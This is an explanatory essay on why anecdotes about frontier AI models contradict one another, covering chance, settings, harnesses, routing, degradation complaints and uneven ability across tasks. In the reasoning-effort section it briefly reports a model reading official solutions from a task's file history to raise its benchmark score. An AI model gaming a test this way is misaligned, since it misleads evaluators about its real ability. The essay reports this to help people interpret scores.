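# Why practitioners' anecdotes about frontier model capabilities contradict one another

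## What a capability report says, and when two reports conflict

Much of what the public knows about the newest AI systems comes from anecdotes. A programmer, professor or journalist gives a system a task and describes the result in a post or column. Companies and research groups also publish formal tests, but anecdotes arrive sooner and cover more varied and unusual tasks. Anecdotes also disagree, often flatly, and often about the same system in the same month.

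In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra. Caswell (2026), in *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, asked it for a website to organise family life and had one worth using about 15 minutes later. Nine days after that column, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that Astra has extreme difficulty working out what its user wants, and that most users' feedback was negative. The review also quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who called the system amazing and said it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains.

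It looks as if somebody must be wrong. Quite possibly nobody is, but showing that takes some vocabulary and a little probability.

### How a frontier model produces an answer

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra a frontier model, and the company offers it for customers' hardest projects. Claude Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is another. Both are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue.

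The user supplies a prompt, which is the request plus any accompanying text or files. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose that early in a programming task the model gives 70% to a word that commits it to one method and 30% to a word that commits it to another. It takes the second method in three runs out of ten, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. The same prompt sent twice can therefore produce two quite different programs, and perhaps only one of them works.

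Most people use a model through other software. A harness (or scaffold) gives the model tools, files and memory, and lets it work in repeated steps instead of answering once. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, scored 63% on it, and 99% with a different harness.

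Reasoning effort controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* treats it as something for users to calibrate. Whether Fable 5.2 is "the best model" on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis depends on this setting. Mowshowitz notes that it leads the index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at 62 points one setting lower.

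### Capability and performance

A model's performance is what it did with a given prompt, tools, settings and number of tries, while its capability is what it can do under some feasible way of using it. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 as one between competence and performance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI. Its example is the false-belief test, which asks, for instance, where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away. A child may fail because she does not understand how the question is worded. A model that has learned only to continue text may fail because it cannot answer in the form the test requires, even though it gives the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. In both cases the competence may well be there despite the poor performance, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI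 Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point for professional testers.

Researchers do not all use the word "capability" in this way, and some tests leave it undefined. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, criticises evaluators for treating benchmark scores as measurements of capability without specifying what the capability is. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar tasks, never the outcome of a single sample. A model that proves a hard theorem once in fifty tries lacks the capability by that standard, but has it by the "some feasible way" standard, provided that somebody can run fifty tries and recognise the correct proof.

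The stricter sense of "capability" suits a manager deciding whether to hand over routine work, while the wider sense suits anyone who wants to know what a model might do for a determined user. Finding that out takes deliberate effort, which evaluators call elicitation. Using "capability" only in the wider sense, and treating reliability as a separate quantity, at least prevents disagreements that are only about the word's meaning.

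### The parts of an anecdote

To tell what performance an anecdote reports, a reader needs to know the model version, the settings, the tools, the task, the wording of the request, the input, the number of tries, and who judged the result. Few anecdotes give all of these, though *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) comes close.

Toumbourou, who had early access to Fable 5.2, asked it to finish a fighting game that his young nephew had designed for his birthday. He gave the model scans of the boy's drawings of his heroes and twelve villains, the code from an earlier attempt, an image generator, a sound-effects service and permission to use anything it found online. The report includes the full prompt, which asks for a game as fun as the arcade classics, calls the model a world-class game developer and leaves most decisions to it. The model ran once, unattended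 overnight, and was allowed to start from scratch. By morning it had rewritten most of the code, made roughly 175 images and 140 audio clips, and built a bot that played through all twelve stages so that it could check the screenshots for faults. Toumbourou and his nephew judged the result, and the nephew said the game was exactly as he had imagined it.

With that much detail, readers can see how the same household could have produced a different report. Toumbourou had already made a version in June, mostly with two older models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a ready-made template. It worked, but was not worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. An honest post in June would have described a disappointment. The detail also shows that "one-shotted" covers only the overnight run, which produced a complete game. The family then asked for several changes, including new powers and a cast of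 extra relatives, and each took a further request.

Version numbers are easy to drop, and dropping one can reverse a report's meaning. Shumer's *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (September 2026) praised that model as much better at understanding intent and dealing with ambiguity. Mowshowitz's complaint in November was nearly the opposite, but it was about GPT-6.2. Anyone who remembers both as verdicts on "Astra" will think they contradict each other, although they concern different versions.

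Settings vary nearly as much, sometimes even for the same person. Shumer used medium effort for everyday work and a setting called Ultra for bigger experiments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its mid-priced model, Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks. Mowshowitz nonetheless sets that model to maximum for editing and keeps Fable for harder things. All of these people could truthfully say they had "tried the latest model".

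### Four claims that sound alike

People easily move from "it did this for me" to "it can do this", then to "it does this". These are separate claims, and a single trial bears on each differently.

| Claim | What makes it true | Effect of one success | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did X | One occasion on which the model did X | Settles it | None |
| It can do X | Some feasible way of using the model yields X | Settles it, if the success was genuine | Very little |
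| It usually does X | In stated conditions, the model succeeds more than half the time | Slight support | Slight evidence against |
| It cannot do X | No feasible way of using the model yields X | Refutes it, if the success was genuine | Slight support |

"Genuine" rules out a lucky guess, an answer the model had seen word for word in training, and unacknowledged help from the user. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and argues that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. It differs from the table mostly in how broadly it defines X. For example, a correct proof of one theorem shows that a model can prove that theorem, but not that it can do number theory.

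Two reports contradict each other only when they cannot both be true. "It worked for me" and "it failed for me" never contradict each other, because they describe different occasions. "It can do X" is compatible with any number of failures, although a long run of failures in competent attempts should make people doubt it. Two reports do contradict each other if one person says "it can do X" and another says "it cannot do X" about the same version, or if one says "it usually does X" and the other says "it usually doesn't", under the same conditions and by the same standard of success.

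Caswell and Mowshowitz do not meet that test. Caswell's claim is about what the model did, which was to build a family website that one user liked. Many different websites would presumably have satisfied that user, so little guesswork was needed. Mowshowitz describes what usually happens across many users, and concedes that Astra is highly useful to people who can arrange their work so that they don't need the model's judgement. Brown's remark, qualified by "in some domains", is about what the model can do, and all three claims can be true together.

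Companies' announcements mostly report that a model did X. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among the results of prerelease testing two solved problems in black hole physics and a formal, computer-readable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Such results show that the model can do these things, but not how often it would succeed if it tried again.

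"Usually" is the hardest of the four claims to pin down. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can "reliably" do weeks' worth of human work when people guide and harness them properly. The examples are striking, and include a 3D reconstruction of Umberto Eco's library with about 5,000 identified books placed on its shelves. But examples of success establish only "it did", and showing that the models do such work "reliably" requires a success rate. The condition about proper guidance is also a problem. Guidance surely matters, but unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as proper, every failure can be blamed on poor guidance, and no experience could count against the claim.

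### What chance alone does

If a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and each try is independent, two people who each try it once will both succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In the remaining 48% of cases, one succeeds and the other fails, so their reports conflict even if they don't differ in skill, wording or equipment.

More tries widen the gap between the chance that a model succeeds at least once and the chance that it succeeds every time. If a model succeeds on 60% of independent tries, the chance that it fails all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand, so it almost surely succeeds at least once. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for independent tries with success rate p.

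| Tries (k) | At least one success (pass@k) | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.6% |

Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all, and keeps the best of ten attempts, is judging it by the middle column, while someone who needs the task done correctly every day for ten days is judging it by the last. The first will call the model superb, and the second will call the same model unusable.

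Persistence also affects which user is satisfied when two disagree. If one person allows up to three tries and another only one, they still disagree about 41% of the time, but in roughly nine in ten of those cases the satisfied user is the one who allowed more tries.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but a retry inside the same conversation is not independent, because the model is still working from text that includes the failed answer. Pass@k is also useful only when someone can identify the successful attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so one correct proof among ten attempts is enough. But if only one of ten pieces of legal advice is sound, it is of little use to a client who cannot tell which one it is.

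A model can also average 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks by always succeeding on 60 of them and always failing on the other 40. Retrying a failed task then never helps, and two people get different results only if they try different tasks. Real models show some of both patterns, since their ability is jagged, with strengths and weaknesses where people would not expect them.

### Same prompt, same model

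The hardest case for this analysis is when two people send an identical prompt to an identical model and report opposite results. In practice, the inputs often turn out to differ, since one app may add hidden instructions or recall earlier conversations where another does not. Even when the version, settings, tools and input all match, two sources of disagreement remain.

One reason two reports conflict is chance. If two people each try a task once, and each has a 60% chance of success, their results will differ 48% of the time. When both have the same success rate, the chance of disagreement peaks at 50%, for a model that succeeds half the time, and falls to 9.5% for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

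The other is the judge. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, but to make it engaging and fun. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Mollick was satisfied only after giving more feedback, and could not say whether the problem was a difference in taste, a failure to specify what was wanted, or a weakness in the AI. A teacher who wanted a rigorous syllabus might have accepted the first version and reported a success.

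A success rate depends on both the model and the standard used to judge its outputs. Suppose a lenient judge would accept 60% of a model's outputs for a prompt and a strict judge would accept only 30%. If each runs the prompt once, they will reach opposite verdicts 54% of the time. If they had the same standard, chance differences in the outputs would make them disagree at most 50% of the time.

The two people don't contradict each other as long as they report only what happened. If the disappointed one writes "it cannot do this", the other's success refutes that claim, provided both mean the same thing by "this". If one writes "it usually works" and the other writes "it usually doesn't", they do contradict each other, and one try each cannot settle who is right. Even ten tries may mislead, because a model that succeeds 60% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds in about one of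 every six batches of ten. With a hundred tries, the chance of that drops below 2%.

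## Different systems behind the same product name

Two people who send the same prompt to the same model can still report opposite results, but many people who disagree are using different models. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gave this as half of his explanation for the growing gap between people who find AI astonishing and people who find it laughable.

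Karpathy says many sceptics tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and based their view of AI on it. The blunders they laugh at are real but come from free or outdated models. Paying for the best model would not fully change their minds either, because the biggest recent gains have been in programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy attributes this partly to training on rewards that can be checked automatically and partly to where companies expect to make money. Someone who pays $200 a month but mostly asks for advice or help with writing sees much less of the progress than a programmer does.

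Karpathy based his description of sceptics on a social media feed, so his argument doesn't establish how many of them fit it. It is easier to check whether products under one name ran such different models.

### The voice-mode example

Karpathy's example was Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. It was fumbling simple questions in viral videos while OpenAI's paid coding agent, Codex, could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the post and explained that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o era and gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Many users didn't know this, since it seems natural to assume that the AI people can talk to is the smartest one.

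Even within ChatGPT, the model depended on whether the user typed or spoke. When OpenAI moved voice into the ordinary chat window, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that text chat used GPT-5.1, while voice used GPT-4o for subscribers and the smaller GPT-4o mini for free users. The same person could therefore get a good answer to a typed question and a bad answer when asking it aloud.

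This example is out of date because OpenAI replaced the old voice mode with GPT-Live in July 2026. At launch, GPT-Live passed harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. Access still differed by price. Quartz (2026) reported that users would get a "mini" version by default and that paid tiers would have the larger one. Clips from that spring are evidence only about the old voice model.

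### Tiers, routing and hidden instructions

A subscription often determines which models a customer can use and which settings they can change. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could raise the reasoning effort, but Fortune (2026) reported that Pro customers using the desktop version of Claude could not. Anthropic had also introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets the amount of reasoning for each task, so two requests from the same account could get different amounts.

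Routing means that software, not the user, picks the model or server that handles a request. GPT-Live's handover to GPT-5.5 is a disclosed example. Customers who buy access through a reseller may have their requests routed without being told. *KBF* (2026) audited seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a cheap and an upgraded price. The cheap tier's answers deviated from the reference model's on five platforms, and the upgraded tier's did so on one. These deviations are consistent with a platform substituting another model but do not prove it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort a customer buys, and found three different results for the same model across four of them.

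Chat products add a system prompt, instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see, and may add memories of earlier chats and tools such as web search. Programmers can avoid much of this by using the API, which lets other software call the model. Most benchmark scores come from the API, but most people use the chat product.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, through both the API and the chat product. They ran each prompt five times by each route, with memory and personalisation off. Accuracy was lower in the chat product for every system, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The largest gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 19 points, on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Rankings also changed, so two careful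 testers using different routes could have recommended different models. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%).

The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat results by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's, but neither this nor changing the sampling and reasoning settings closed the accuracy gap. They could not confirm that the chat product and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

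### How much reasoning effort changes

Changing only the effort setting can take a model from failing most problems to solving nearly all of them. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting of eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. On 30 competition math problems, with ten attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Terra got 7.3% right with reasoning switched off, 89.7% at low effort and 97.0% at extra-high. Two people who tried the same problem, one with reasoning off and the other at extra-high, would get opposite results about nine times in ten.

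Most of that gain came from turning reasoning on rather than from raising the effort level. In the maze test in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 similarly solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. Claude models solved between two and six at every setting, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort usually helps less than turning reasoning on in the first place, and it sometimes lowers the score. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out physical situations from images, and *Bench the Weights* (2026) tests whether they can debug neural networks. In both, higher reasoning effort raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

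| Model and task | Lower setting | Higher setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mathematics | 7.3% (none) | 97.0% (extra-high) | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mathematics | 55.3% (none) | 99.7% (high) | Sun and colleagues |
| Sol, physical reasoning | 59.5% (low) | 74.0% (high) | *CaveBench* |
| Gemini, physical reasoning | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) | *CaveBench* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, debugging | 12% (low) | 24% (extra-high) | *Bench the Weights* |
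| Gemini 4 Neon, debugging | 37% (medium) | 25% (extra-high) | *Bench the Weights* |

Some of these reversals are probably noise. In *Bench the Weights*, two runs of one model at the same setting scored 18% and 28%. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved, but repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance alone produces losses at about that rate. Gemini's fall on *CaveBench*, from 31 correct answers out of 200 to 16, is harder to attribute to chance.

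Extra effort could also hurt because long reasoning takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, Qwen 3.8 Max had a shorter window than the other models and accounted for all 65 runs that ran out of space. Its score fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort on the same test, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high.

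Higher effort can also change how a model solves a task. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks whose file history still contained the official solution. The model read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. A high score at the top setting may therefore come partly from information the model's tools let it look up.

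### How much the harness changes

Published estimates of how much the harness affects scores seem to differ. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro's software tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on a similar test.

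Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such numbers come from single runs, even though ten repeats of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models through three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run, while swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal harness with a single tool, and 38 in OpenCode.

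Some pairings of harness and model did show real effects. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a length limit cut off its response. But OpenCode led the minimal harness by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A practitioner's recommendation of a harness may therefore hold only for the model they tried it with.

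How a harness manages memory can also greatly affect results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a very small context window and changed how the harness shortened old material and responded when work stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

These findings are compatible if a harness matters mainly when it supplies something the model would otherwise lack. The three harnesses Liu and Han compared all let a model read files, edit them and run commands. A model in a bare chat window can do none of that, so for programming the gap between a chat window and any of the three is surely much larger than the gaps among them. Having those tools or not also separates many of the people in Karpathy's two groups. Among full coding harnesses, the task matters far more than the harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task accounts for 32% of the variation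 in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%.

Token use varies more between harnesses than success rates do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of at most 8 points in success rate between three harnesses, but a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. A customer with a usage limit would notice the difference in token use well before any change in quality.

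### When users say a model got worse

People who complain that a model has declined are also comparing two systems, but at different times. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others. Chance explains little of this, since the same version gave a different answer only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes.

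The main objection to the study is that it measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. If a test asks for only the answer and the newer version gives the same answer with an explanation, an automatic checker may mark it wrong, even though rewording the request would restore the old score. Chen and colleagues' analysis partly supports this objection, because they traced much of GPT-4's change to its following instructions less often. But a customer whose carefully written prompt stops working is still worse off, even if the model could do the task as well as before.

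Developers can also change a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many updates happen silently. Gradual drift seems small by comparison. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots scored presidential actions over 25 days, and most chatbots' scores changed very little after the first day. Mistral's scores changed more, mostly because of a single change to its system mid-month.

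The strongest support for users' complaints comes from developers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, confirmed that three bugs had degraded Claude's answers since August. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change on 29 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Because the system tended to keep a user on the same server, some had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic acknowledged that the bugs led to "confusing and contradictory reports", but denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

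In April 2026 the company confirmed a second wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It told users, but most kept the new default, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in sessions that had been idle for over an hour kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes it also explains reports of usage limits running out too fast.
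- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt held the model to very short replies. On one evaluation, the line cost 3%.

The API was unaffected, so a programmer using it could truthfully have said that nothing had changed. Willison concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that people often blame the model by mistake. They tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness with the model fixed and found that token use nearly doubled without a significant improvement in success.

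OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex only partly supported users' complaints of a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no single large fault that would explain one, but the team found slightly worse results on some older hardware and lower accuracy in long conversations that the software had summarised repeatedly. A bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also been adding more tools to their setups, and the team's evaluations favoured simple setups.

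Other complaints have no such support so far. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (September 2026) collected posts from paying users who thought Claude Fable 5.1 was a step backwards, and from others in the same discussions who called Fable extraordinarily useful. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users say that the model no longer works as long at its extra-high setting and seems less capable. Shorter running times are weak evidence of degradation, because the model may have become faster. The audit of resellers also found that response time did not show whether a model had reasoned enough.

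Complaints have been most clearly right when they described a specific symptom, such as stray foreign characters or sudden forgetfulness, and kept growing in number for weeks. Even then, users noticed the change more reliably than they identified its cause. Published fault reports don't show how often complaints are right, because developers have little to publish when they find nothing. A developer's failure to find a fault also doesn't prove there is none, since Anthropic's own evaluations initially missed the problems on both occasions. Users who have kept old prompts and results can get better evidence by rerunning those prompts several times, both in the product and through the API. If only the product's results have got worse, the model is probably not the cause.

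## Uneven ability across tasks that look alike

Two people can use the same version of a model, with the same settings and harness, and still disagree about its abilities because they gave it different tasks. Current models have a jagged capability profile, which means their strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from a person's. A model that can prove a theorem may miscount the mugs in a picture. Success at one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another that looks just as easy.

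A single bad answer doesn't show whether a model is weak, unreliable or jagged. Suppose two tasks look equally hard to a person. A weak model usually fails at both. An unreliable model succeeds at each about six times in ten, so a second try often helps. A jagged model nearly always succeeds at one and nearly always fails at the other.

Repeating the tasks can therefore settle a disagreement that came from chance, but it makes a disagreement stronger when two people tried different tasks on a model whose ability is uneven. Each person gets the same result every time and grows more confident in a conclusion that is wrong for the other's task.

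### The consultants' experiment

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. It studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked either with GPT-4 or without AI. On 18 realistic tasks within the model's ability, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who started below average improved on their own earlier scores by 43%, and those who started above average improved by 17%.

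The researchers also chose one task beyond the model's ability, on which consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. A consultant who had seen only this task could honestly have reported that AI makes people worse at their jobs.

The researchers picked the task because it was hard for the model, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting work but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, which makes the experiment weak evidence of where today's models fail.

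### Measuring unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on a model's unevenness. They compare the model's score on each task with people's scores:

z = (model's score − people's average) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, so z = 1 means that the model is one such spread above the average person. A model can be so far ahead of people at some tasks that a single z-score would swamp the rest. The researchers therefore clip the scores at a limit, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

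J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ÷ N ]

The index is 0 for any model whose gap from human performance is the same on every task, whether the model is better or worse than people, so it measures unevenness separately from average ability.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People averaged 6.24 points in the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models, scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, or 1.50.

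| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Two tasks are too few to show whether Gemini was becoming smoother overall, and Morris and colleagues use these figures only to illustrate the method. If a third task were added on which both models scored two standard deviations below people, the index would rise from 1.70 to 1.76, even though the original scores had not changed.

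The mathematics score also compares the models with experts, while the puzzle score compares them with a more general group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would surely have done much better at mathematics, which would have raised their indexes.

The result therefore depends heavily on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest building the list from cognitive abilities such as memory, from practical skills such as coding, or from what customers use AI for. The same model's ability could look even on one list and uneven on another.

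### Easy questions that models fail

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a much broader test in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes, and wrote new questions of the same kind. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy to explain, need no special knowledge and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

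Four people tried each question using only pen and paper or a blank notepad, and the researchers kept the questions that at least three of them got right. On these questions, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The researchers made three variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the logic. The final exam has 136 of these four-question families, or 544 questions.

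The researchers ran 18 models on every question six times, without tools. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, at least once in four tries, and on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question.

| Model | One try | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
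| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Astra makes few mistakes, and almost all of them recur on the same questions. If its 2.2% error rate were pure chance, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a small number of questions, which is also why four tries barely improve on one. Chance plays a much larger part in Flash-Lite's mistakes, since extra tries raise its success from 68.7% to 83.6%. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions with mixed results.

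The exam also gives direct evidence that models' strengths differ from people's. On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). On the final questions, the models did best on the mathematical group (98%) and worst on the visual one (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

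Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so these rates don't measure how often a model fails at everyday requests. But 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't selected to make those models fail. The models also worked without tools, and a harness that let them zoom in on a picture or run code might well have prevented some of the failures.

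### Proofs and freelance work

Harder work shows large contrasts too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects that clients had paid for as at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

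The best of these models still fell short of a professional on most projects. Yet in the same month, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Fable 5.2 had already turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Someone who commissions a product animation and someone who reads the mathematics news could form very different ideas of what AI can do.

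This comparison exaggerates the unevenness, however, because the proofs were chosen because they succeeded, while 41.3% is the success rate across a fixed set of projects. Freelance work also requires a finished product that satisfies a client, whereas a proof only has to be correct.

GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Humanity's First Exam, 96.8% to 93.4% on one try, but did only about half as well on the freelance projects. Two people can therefore both have good evidence and still disagree about which model is better.

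### Why ability is uneven

One explanation is that companies can train models much harder on tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when the program can run code or compare a number with the right answer. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner contrasts mathematics and coding with business strategy, where the results may take years to appear, and with arranging summer camps for several children. Arranging camps takes no great intellect, but it is hard to write a program that scores the plan. Karpathy also attributed the especially fast progress in programming to checkable answers.

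An assessment by the independent evaluator METR (2026) fits this explanation. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This is only weak support, because METR's statement doesn't cover how much the model improved on tasks that are hard to check.

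How easily answers can be checked also doesn't explain some large differences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research work without human help. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Tests can check code fairly easily, so we would expect a better result on the coding work if checking were the reason. The coding jobs may have been longer or harder.

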